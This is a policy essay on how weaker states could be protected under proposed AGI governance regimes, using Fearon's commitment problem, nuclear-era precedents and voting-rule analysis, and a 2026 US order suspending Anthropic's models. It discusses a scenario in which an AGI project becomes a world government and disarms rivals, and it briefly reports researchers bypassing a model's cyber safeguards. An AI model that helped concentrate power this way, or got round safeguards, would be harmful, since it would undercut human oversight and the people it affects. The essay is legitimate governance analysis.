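Under plain MAIM, a country such as Malawi would benefit if the great powers prevented each other from dominating the world, but it could not make them act on its behalf. If they agreed to divide the gains among themselves, it would get nothing from deterrence.

Shareholding would at least give a poor country something of its own. If its government invested $500 million in a company worth $1 trillion, its 0.05% stake would be worth $5 billion if the company's value rose tenfold. That could pay for many schools and hospitals, but few poor countries have $500 million to spare. Bostrom acknowledges that their citizens would have very little influence per person, but replies that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. Charities and other organisations could buy shares on their behalf, although the poor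 would then depend on how those organisations voted. Forethought's coalition would give countries in good standing a stake without charging them for it.

The terms of the Multi-Sovereign strategy are more generous to poor states. If each member counted equally towards the 30%, poor states voting together could halt the most powerful AI systems in the world. The organisation would also let computing quotas reflect population and need more closely, so a large, poor country could receive more computing than it could ever buy. The leading states would find these terms the hardest to accept, and the plan for persuading them relies partly on European missiles. A poor state could support that pressure with a vote or a speech, but other governments would decide how far to take it, and their decisions could expose the poor state to the consequences of a war.

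## Can promises bind a state that has become far stronger?

A state with no arsenal and little capital cannot deter an AGI project or buy a large stake in one, so its protection would consist mostly of promises. Governments would make these promises while they still needed one another's chips, money or consent. The real test would come later, if one party had pulled far ahead and no longer needed anything from the others.

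### How a project could become a world government

Forethought thinks the first AGI project might become a de facto world government, so it wants the project to give outsiders credible reassurance. Someone in the project has to decide whom the AGI obeys. The obvious choice is the governing board, which would then control the AGI and the systems it later built. If an intelligence explosion quickly produced superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm the other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. It could still give power back, for instance by publishing the model weights, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls this scenario speculative and also lists less dramatic outcomes, such as slow progress and competitors who soon catch up.

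For the project to get that far ahead, progress would have to be fast, last a long time and depend little on outsiders. Forethought says nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion would meet these conditions, but does not rule out that it could.

The evidence on concentration is mixed. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but it depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for its best chips. Speed matters mainly relative to how far behind rivals are. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused. If AI research were automated within weeks, a rival six months behind would be far too late. If the process took two years, the same rival could start automating its own research a quarter of the way through and would have time to respond. With its Mythos model, Anthropic already has a capability that most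 governments lack, though that is far from running the world economy. How long rapid progress would last is the hardest condition to judge, and the plan's author now expects a more muted explosion than he once did.

How easily others can restrain an AI project depends partly on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking parts. A coalition would be harder to restrain, since it could contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong countries outside. It would therefore weaken the bargaining position of countries that had not joined, even as it gave allies some protection from Washington.

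Nuclear weapons might protect a state from complete domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would need to make retaliation against it tolerable, and says it is far from clear that AI could achieve this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a country that alone develops superintelligence a better than 50% chance of doing so. Neither view rests on much data. The disagreement matters less to states without nuclear weapons, such as Chile, because an AI project could overpower them long before it could safely threaten Russia.

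### The commitment problem

A promise can fail even when the state making it is honest and known to be honest. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon started from the fact that war is destructive, so there should always be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them $20. Each expects $30 from war, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

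Two states may still fight if one of them is getting stronger. The rising state can offer a fair split today, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court or police force will hold it to the old terms. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept more than a future attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when Germany and Austria worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have gained by promising not to press too hard in the Balkans. But Austria would still have had to put up with a bolder Russian policy once Russia was stronger, so the promise was hardly worth proposing.

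Fearon's model makes the reasoning exact. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 from the next period on, and the winner of a war takes the whole stake from then on. The weight that both states put on the next period is δ, and c is the declining state's cost of war, in units of one period's stake. To avoid a war, the rising state can give up everything in the first period, but afterwards it will demand as much as it can get without a fight. The declining state does better to fight at once if

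δ·p2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

This holds as long as the rising state's later demand, p2 + c(1 − δ), does not exceed the whole stake. If the demand is larger, the rising state takes everything, and the formula overstates how much war the declining state would accept.

Take δ = 0.9 and p1 = 0.5. The stake is then worth 10 over all periods. If war costs the declining state 2, fighting now is worth half of 10 minus 2, or 3. The value of peace depends on how strong the rival becomes:

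| Rival's later chance of winning (p2) | Declining state's later share per period | Value of peace | Value of war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 0.80 or more | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If the rival's strength rises only to 0.55, the declining state can wait without any promise, because it will still be strong enough to defend a share. If it rises to 0.95, the declining state will get nothing after the first period, however carefully the treaty is drafted. Limiting the rival's growth therefore does more than improving the treaty's wording, provided the limit is strict enough. In this example, holding the rival to 0.55 removes the reason to fight, but holding it to 0.80 changes nothing.

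The cost of war, c, also matters. With the same δ and p1, war is worthwhile for any c below 4 if p2 is 0.6 or higher, only for c below 0.4 if p2 is 0.56, and never if p2 is 0.555 or less. A state that war would ruin has a c well above 4, so it will submit rather than fight and may lose everything in dispute. Most countries would be in this position towards a superintelligent project, so the project would have less reason to reassure them than to reassure China or Russia.

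A rising state that fears attack can benefit from limiting its own strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A power that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours make matching gains, so that they had less reason to attack. A leading AI state could similarly let others have chips or a copy of its model weights.

The problem also arises when the bargain itself shifts power. Powell (2006) found that this and the other kinds of commitment problem Fearon described are closely related. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A government that agrees to stop training frontier models, or to hand over its chips, faces much the same difficulty, because the concession reduces its power to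 enforce what it was promised in return.

### How well the model fits

The model has only two states, which both foresee a single jump in power and agree on the odds. Neither minds taking risks. The rising state sets the terms, faces no penalty for breaking a promise, and has no allies or voters to consider. In reality, several of these assumptions fail at once, usually in ways that make war less attractive.

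States have also acted against the model's predictions. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that a rising state should want peace while it grows, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War as weak and rising states. Some declining states have chosen not to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries became nuclear powers.

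Governments might also hold back from preventive war over AI, if only because they do not believe in superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence, which would lower the risk of such a war. But the paper says a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. On this view, promises would be under the most strain once the evidence became convincing.

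### What the nuclear powers promised

States that gave up nuclear weapons have received two kinds of promise. In a *negative security assurance*, a nuclear power promises not to use nuclear weapons against them. In a *positive security assurance*, it promises to help if someone else attacks or threatens them with such weapons. The Budapest Memorandum (*Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty...*, 1994) contains both. Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would not use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless that state joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies. They also reaffirmed that they would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine were attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons.

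Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945, so the negative assurance has never been broken. But states outside the treaty have also been spared, so the promise cannot fully explain this restraint. The positive assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the three powers undertook only to ask the Security Council for help, and each has a veto there.

They also promised Ukraine that they would respect its independence and existing borders, refrain from force, and not use economic pressure to subordinate it. Five of the memorandum's six paragraphs reaffirm existing commitments. In the sixth, the signatories agree to consult one another if a question arises about the other five. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to defend Ukraine, give a court power to rule on violations, or set a penalty for them.

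Ukraine had wanted stronger guarantees. According to the American law and security publication Lawfare, one draft contained legally binding obligations, including a duty to hold consultations to help Ukraine if its borders were threatened and to sanction the state responsible. The US secretary of state, James Baker, reportedly lost his temper with Ukraine's foreign minister during the denuclearisation talks and warned of "appropriate actions". Under pressure from Washington and Moscow, Ukraine accepted the weaker text. A smaller state negotiating with the great powers over AI could easily be pressured into weaker terms too.

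Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Vague wording was not the main cause, since the two countries had also recognised their existing borders in a 1997 treaty of friendship, which was in force when Russian troops took Crimea. The stronger draft would have helped only if the consultations had led other governments to act. In the Euromaidan Press article *We do not trust empty pledges anymore*, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, says his country now needs "robust security guarantees".

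Budapest is closer to the Finnish case than to Germany's fear of Russia in 1914, because Ukraine's own concession changed the balance. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the arsenal eliminated in Ukraine as the world's third largest. It is less certain how much protection Ukraine gave up, because the institute's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) describes the warheads as deteriorating. It also says that Ukraine traded them for nuclear fuel, forgiveness of oil and gas debts, and international standing. Russia could not take back fuel that Ukrainian reactors had already used, but it could break its promise about borders at any time.

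Libya is a less clear example. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and relations with Washington and London improved. In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. Libya had no written assurance comparable to Ukraine's, and the Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians, so the intervention was not a simple breach of promise. A government considering disarmament may still notice that the Western leaders who made the deal, George W. Bush and Tony Blair, had left office by 2011.

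Patell and Guest call this the *type shift* problem. A state's intentions can change because new people take office or the same people want different things once they have more power. Domestic law may not prevent this. An American president is supposed to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days, but in 2011 the administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities. The wording of some proposed reforms would leave a similar gap, since an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over within a week.

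### Troops, bases and hostages

An alliance is more credible when the stronger ally has soldiers in the weaker ally's country. American troops in South Korea would be caught up in an invasion from the start, so Washington could not easily decide afterwards to stay out. The troops also make the invader less likely to win, which lowers p2 in Fearon's model. Ukraine had no such troops on its soil in 2014. Fearon lists supporting troops abroad among the costly steps that can make a state's declared intentions believable.

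This solution carries over poorly to AI. Stationed troops protect a country from a third state, but a country outside an American AGI project may need protection from the United States itself, which more American soldiers would not provide.

Expensive gestures would not make a much stronger state's promises credible either. A state that plans to dominate the others also wants to keep them calm until it is ready, and Patell and Guest argue that it has even more to gain from this than a peaceful state does. It would therefore accept any loss that it would bear whether or not it later kept its promise. A promise becomes more credible only if the state would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

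They suggest an *escrow*, in which an independent party holds something valuable that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. For example, the United States might place many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would also weaken the attacker, so it would work a little like stationed troops.

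The idea has several weaknesses. If the chips return to the United States on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then. A deposit that looks huge today may be trivial to an economy transformed by AI, an example of what Patell and Guest call the *power shift* problem. A much stronger United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same moment. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such a measure today, and are not sure it should.

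Patell and Guest also consider technical restraints built into AI systems and weapons, which would ideally make the attack impossible instead of just costly.

### What assurances can still do

A weak promise may be enough to prevent war when rivals are uncertain about the danger they face. Patell and Guest observe that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. Each doubt makes an immediate war less attractive, so the promise does not have to prevent war on its own.

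Fearon's model illustrates this with the earlier numbers and a war cost of 2. Suppose the rival will either rise to a 95% chance of winning or stay at 50%, and still concedes everything in the first period. The declining state should wait if it thinks the chance of a rise is below about 26%. If the rise is certain, but the rival promises to split the stake equally afterwards, the declining state should wait if it thinks the promise has at least a 44% chance of being kept. These percentages depend on invented numbers, but in the model a promise can prevent a war even if the government doesn't fully trust it. The rival may still break the promise later, after the declining state has lost its chance to resist.

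Reputation gives a state some reason to keep a promise, but Patell and Guest think this is probably not enough to make the promise credible on its own. States and leaders with a record of restraint are easier to believe, and Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which the prospect of political damage from breaking an assurance helped to make it credible. They add that a country with powerful AI would perhaps rather grow rich in peace than rule the world as a hated tyrant. But they doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise if doing so had benefited them, and a state that dominates everyone has little to fear from foreign opinion.

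Law helps mainly by giving other states a reason to act. Ukraine registered the Budapest Memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014, twenty years after signing it and some months after losing Crimea. The memorandum did not protect Ukraine's territory, but it put Russia's broken promise on record. Many governments later imposed sanctions on Russia and armed Ukraine, though they also had the UN Charter and their own security to consider, so the memorandum's contribution is hard to judge. Such a record would be of little use against a state too strong for sanctions or weapons to affect. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes the general point that other countries, by definition, cannot meaningfully constrain a state with a decisive advantage.

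A promise is also more likely to work before any state pulls ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if a race to superintelligence carries a real risk of war, uncontrolled AI or domestic upheaval, the United States and China would both prefer that neither built it. Each would then cooperate if it expected the other to. A conditional promise can help create that expectation without requiring either side to give up something it wants. Even so, the paper questions whether any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. This favours an agreement that limits development now over a promise about how the winner will behave, provided that states can check each other's compliance.

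Because intentions can change, the stronger state also needs to repeat its reassurances. Patell and Guest recommend regular diplomacy, partly so that Washington can learn whether rivals believe its promises before they resort to force. They concede that private assurances are weak evidence because they require no sacrifice. A temporary promise may still be useful if other states expect to catch up, since it only has to last until they do.

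### The pledge in the coalition treaty

The sovereignty pledge in Forethought's draft treaty is in one respect weaker than the Budapest Memorandum. Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders did not depend on Russia's continued approval of Ukraine's conduct, whereas the project would owe its pledge only to countries it judged to be in good standing. If an outsider were accused of a cyber attack on a member, the member's partners would judge the case.

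The draft does not say whether countries start in good standing or have to be voted into it. A ruling on good standing needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block one with its 52%. That veto could protect countries that start in good standing from removal, but if countries have to be voted in, Washington could use it to keep any of them out. On the project's first day, Washington might not need anyone else's votes to decide either way.

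The timing is also bad for outsiders, who would give up large training runs at once and receive protection from a project that might become much stronger every year. Their right to buy access to models would not reduce the project's advantage, because the models would stay on its machines. In Fearon's model, they would be helping to raise p2 in return for a promise about what happens afterwards.

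Before signing, an outsider could ask for an unconditional pledge not to violate its sovereignty, so that in a dispute over training it might lose trade or profits but not its protection. It could also ask to be in good standing by default, and to lose that standing only after a ruling by judges whom the project did not appoint. These changes would make a breach easier to prove, which matters as long as some other state is strong enough to respond. To ensure that such states continue to exist, the treaty would also have to limit how far the project can pull ahead, or place enough chips and usable model weights outside the control of the project's leader. Outsiders should ask for the chips and weights to be delivered before they stop their own training, because they will have less to bargain with afterwards.

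## Who decides: votes, vetoes and international ownership

Under the draft coalition treaty, members would vote on whether an outsider had kept the rules, so the outsider's protection would depend on who could block a decision. Members have a similar problem among themselves. If each of them can veto everything, a small state can block new duties, but a state that cheats can also block any action against it. If a majority can decide everything, a state consents only once, when it signs, and may later have to obey rules it would never have accepted.

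A member needs the most control over changes to the treaty, because these alter what it agreed to, and much less over routine matters such as choosing a contractor. A finding that a member has cheated cannot depend on that member's own vote. The hardest cases are decisions that look technical but also alter what members agreed to, such as lowering the amount of computation a member may use without permission. Governments argued over most of these questions in 1946, when they tried to put nuclear energy under international control.

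### International ownership of dangerous activities

Early in 1946 the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, for a plan to control atomic energy. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished that March, argued that a simple ban on atomic weapons would be unrealistic and that inspection could not make it safe. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would itself mine uranium, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Once the plan was in full operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, the materials for them or the plants that produced those materials.

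International ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know it was a violation without having to work out its purpose. A ban on frontier training outside a joint AI project would work similarly.

States would keep everything else, including most research and the safer power reactors, under licence. The planners wanted to leave as much as possible in national hands, so that security would not seem to require giving up too much. The Authority would choose which countries hosted its plants, but each host could choose the site within its borders, take the electricity at the plant and decide how to distribute it.

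The planners assumed that a host country might one day seize the plant on its soil. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says a UN guard could offer little more than token resistance to the host's army. The Authority would therefore spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to maintain a strategic balance. If one host seized the facilities on its soil, the others would have similar facilities on theirs, and the seizure would warn them at once. The planners thought the offender would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

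This protected the host countries better than the others. A country without a plant would have none to seize in response to a seizure, and would have to hope that the hosts restrained one another. The plan also relied partly on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which later proved technically impossible. Members of an AI project would have even less warning, because a host could use seized model weights at once.

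The planners left open who could change the line between dangerous and safe activities as knowledge advanced. Some changes might need the approval of individual nations, others only that of a UN body such as the Security Council, and the Authority might decide the rest itself. AI treaties also need to settle who can change their limits. The draft limits agreement gives this power mainly to a council of two governments, while the draft coalition treaty would leave changes to the training limit to an American majority.

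### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress would accept him. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the idea of an international authority and added penalties for five kinds of violation:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material for a bomb illegally
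- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that veto in cases where a state had broken its promises on atomic energy. He argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave no time for a long debate.

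Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Other critics thought the clause unnecessary. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war. No vote in New York could stop them after a final breakdown, but a veto could still block milder penalties, which states would probably want to try first. For a country such as Brazil, which never had a veto, Baruch's clause mattered mainly because no great power could use one to shield itself or a friend.

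The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a draft convention. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of his proposal, adds that each state would also have six months to pass laws against violations. Governments would punish offenders within their own borders, and the Security Council veto would remain. The proposal protected sovereignty much better than Baruch's, but a government that broke the ban was unlikely to punish itself.

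At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko said the American plan would preserve a monopoly, since the United States could keep making bombs until its whole control system was in place. He also said that dropping the requirement that the great powers agree unanimously on sanctions would breach the Charter.

The following month he explained why ownership worried Moscow. According to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he expected the control body to have a majority whose goodwill the Soviet Union could not count on, and he would not let such a body interfere in a state's economic life. He had reason to expect such a majority, because when the Atomic Energy Commission approved its report on 30 December 1946, ten members voted for it while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946).

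The two sides were closer to agreement about inspection. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control and special inspection bodies, as long as they belonged to the Security Council system. Gromyko then told the Council that the inspection body could take some decisions by majority vote. The American delegate, Warren Austin, welcomed Gromyko's agreement that violators must be punished, but still wanted enforcement that did not depend on the Security Council alone.

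The United States also had an informal veto, because Baruch's plan would take effect in stages. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the Americans would give up little until later. Washington could have learned what it wanted and then stopped. Wallace compared this to asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its resources and its scientific progress, before the United States decided whether to go on playing. A fair voting rule would not have solved this problem, because the United States would still have kept its bombs until after the survey.

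### Whether better terms could have succeeded

Historians disagree about how seriously Washington wanted an agreement. Shane Maddock argues that the Baruch Plan was an obvious propaganda ploy. If he is right, nobody had tested whether Moscow would accept a sincere offer. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest other motives for Baruch's changes, including vanity and a wish to protect the United States if the plan failed. They think Roosevelt would probably have handled atomic policy differently had he lived. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman was at first more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

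Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless consider the failure *overdetermined*, meaning that it had more than enough causes. American officials wanted the bomb to make up for their smaller post-war army in Europe. Moscow would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to the Soviet state's survival. Better diplomacy might have settled the dispute over the veto, but it would not have solved either of these problems.

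The Soviet evidence also suggests that better terms would have failed. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. He was speaking forty years afterwards, but his view fits what Stalin did. The case is weaker evidence on whether international ownership can work, because the Authority never existed.

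### Who can block what in regimes that states accepted

The veto that Gromyko defended was part of the bargain that created the United Nations in 1945. Smaller states, notably Australia, tried to narrow it at the San Francisco conference, but the great powers would not join without it. In return, the Charter recognises the sovereign equality of all members and gives each one vote in the General Assembly. It also keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state.

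That protection does not apply when the Security Council enforces peace and security. The Council can impose binding sanctions on a small state that objects, while a permanent member can veto sanctions on itself. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The veto has kept all the great powers in the organisation but has also left it unable to act against any of them.

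The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, ended up close to Gromyko's position on voting. Its board has 35 members. The outgoing board designates 13, chosen mainly for their nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. In June 2025, 19 members voted to find Iran in breach, 11 abstained and 3 voted against. Russia and China voted against but could not block the finding. The board can then report a state to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any punishment.

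Euratom, the European nuclear community founded by treaty in 1957, comes closest to Acheson and Lilienthal's idea of ownership. Article 86 of the treaty makes enriched uranium, plutonium and similar materials the property of the Community. But Article 87 gives states and companies an unlimited right to use what they have lawfully obtained if they follow the treaty's rules, so the Community has fairly little power over users who comply. The European Commission can withdraw material from a company that breaks the safeguards rules, and it can veto decisions by the agency that handles supply contracts. Material that a state has set aside for defence is outside the system, so France could build its nuclear arsenal while a member.

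Urenco, a company that enriches uranium, relies on joint control instead. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to set it up in the Treaty of Almelo of 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and German energy companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments decides unanimously on matters such as technology transfers and cooperation with other countries. In the late 1970s the Dutch used their veto to delay a contract with Brazil because they wanted stricter control of the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce. The Dutch eventually agreed to the contract, but their much larger partners had to negotiate with them first.

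Each founding country now hosts an enrichment plant, so Urenco also has some of the balance that the 1946 planners wanted. But joint control did not stop A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, from taking secret centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s.

| Regime | Decision | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Sanctions or military force | Any permanent member, or any seven of the other ten Council members |
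| UN Charter | Amendments | Any permanent member, or just over a third of all members |
| IAEA | Finding that a state broke its safeguards agreement | No state alone, but half of the board members who vote |
| IAEA | Stricter inspection duties for a state | Normally that state, by refusing to sign |
| Euratom | Decisions of the supply agency | The European Commission |
| Urenco | Decisions of the governments' committee | Any one of the three governments |
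| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | Punishment of a violator | No state alone |

Under the IAEA's rules, a majority can decide whether a state has kept its agreement, but a state normally accepts stricter inspections only by signing a further agreement. This would be a better model for a middle power in an AI regime than a veto over everything, because the middle power could refuse new duties without protecting states that cheat.

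### Comparing the voting rules

*One state one vote* treats members as legal equals, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India. Large states tolerate this partly because most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. They would be less likely to let a majority of small states direct an AI project worth trillions of dollars. Large states more readily accept *weighted votes*, which give more power to members with more people or money. But a few large members, or even one, may then be able to outvote all the others. Under the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone.

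*Unanimity* fully protects every member, but it becomes impractical as membership grows. If each member has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal has an 86% chance of passing with three members, 63% with nine, and under 8% with fifty. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest why Urenco's rule would suit three founders better than a worldwide regime.

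A *double majority* requires enough states and enough weighted votes at the same time. Euratom's original council used one for some decisions. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A measure needed 12 of the 17 votes, cast by at least four of the six members. The table applies each half of that rule separately, and then both together:

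| States in favour | Votes | At least four states | At least 12 votes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany and Italy | 12 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg | 9 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| France, West Germany, Italy and Luxembourg | 13 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the first row, the three large states have enough votes but still need the support of a small state. In the second, the three small states have Italy's support, but France and West Germany can together block them. No single state can block a measure that the other five support.

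Luxembourg gained the most from the double rule. With only the 12-vote threshold, its vote could never have changed a result, because the other members' votes were all even numbers and could not add up to exactly 11. The requirement for four states meant that Luxembourg's vote could decide the result when the three large states wanted something that Belgium and the Netherlands opposed.

When the Commission had proposed the measure, however, the treaty often required only the 12 votes. The three large states could then outvote the others, so the small members had to trust the Commission not to propose anything that harmed them.

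Double majorities protect groups of states better than they protect individual states. If the large states win Luxembourg's vote by offering it a favour, Belgium and the Netherlands are outvoted. A small member of an AI regime would therefore still want its own veto over new duties, and a double majority for decisions such as releasing a model. A state accused of breaking the rules should have no vote on whether it has done so.

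### Fixed weights and changing populations

States that adopt weighted voting must also decide whether the weights can change. In the European Union, most decisions need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, so a growing country gains influence. Forethought proposes fixed weights, which would prevent this even if artificial wombs or digital citizens made a population grow very fast.

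Suppose three members have populations of 100, 60 and 40 million, and votes are proportional to population. The smallest has 20% of the votes. If it creates 300 million digital citizens and the others agree to count them, it has 340 of 500 million people and 68% of the votes, enough to pass a two-thirds threshold alone. If voting weights were fixed at their original values, it would still have 20%.

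The fairness objection is that fixed weights also ignore ordinary population growth. If a world body had permanently allocated votes by population in 1950, when Britain had more people than Nigeria, Britain would still outvote Nigeria today, although Nigeria now has more than three times as many people. If digital citizens turned out to have interests that deserved a vote, fixed weights would ignore them too.

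Regular reviews could correct the weights, but members that benefit from the old ones may resist. At the International Monetary Fund, quotas largely determine members' votes, and changing them requires 85% of the voting power. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block a change alone. The Fund's governors approved a package of reforms in 2010, but it took effect only in 2016, mainly because the US Congress delayed it. An AI treaty could instead adjust the weights by a set formula every ten years and limit how much any country could gain at once. That would make a sudden population increase much less useful, although the founders would still have to agree on who counts as a citizen.

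## Access that other members cannot cut off

A member of a joint project can have a fair share of the votes and still lose its AI service overnight if another government controls the computers that run it. Suppose the treaty gives Portugal a right to use the shared model, which runs in Virginia. If Washington orders the operator to stop serving foreigners, Portugal can protest, sue or call a vote, but its hospitals and tax offices will have no service in the meantime. Once Portugal relies on the model, even a hint that its access is under review could change how it votes on other matters.

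### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the United States gave an order of this kind against a private company, Anthropic, which had just released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners that used it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

| Date | Event |
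|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders, meeting in France, discuss access for "trusted partners" |
| 23 June | A customer sues the US government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
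| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost both models too, though its older models kept working.

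Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require one company to get a licence for a particular export without public consultation. The letter required an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer within a country (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). It cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a provision of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim-controls provision before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says that nobody had previously used the military-intelligence grounds to require a licence for every foreigner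 in the world.

It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export, because a user abroad receives answers but never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a rival can extract part of the technology by training its own model on a huge number of answers. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls. A country that lost access in June would have had to wait for an American court to settle the question.

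The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the release, but Britain had no say in whether the bypass justified a shutdown.

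Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised US officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards. Commerce said it lifted the controls because of the company's commitments, but kept the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The department's export-control chief later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

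### What allied governments said and did

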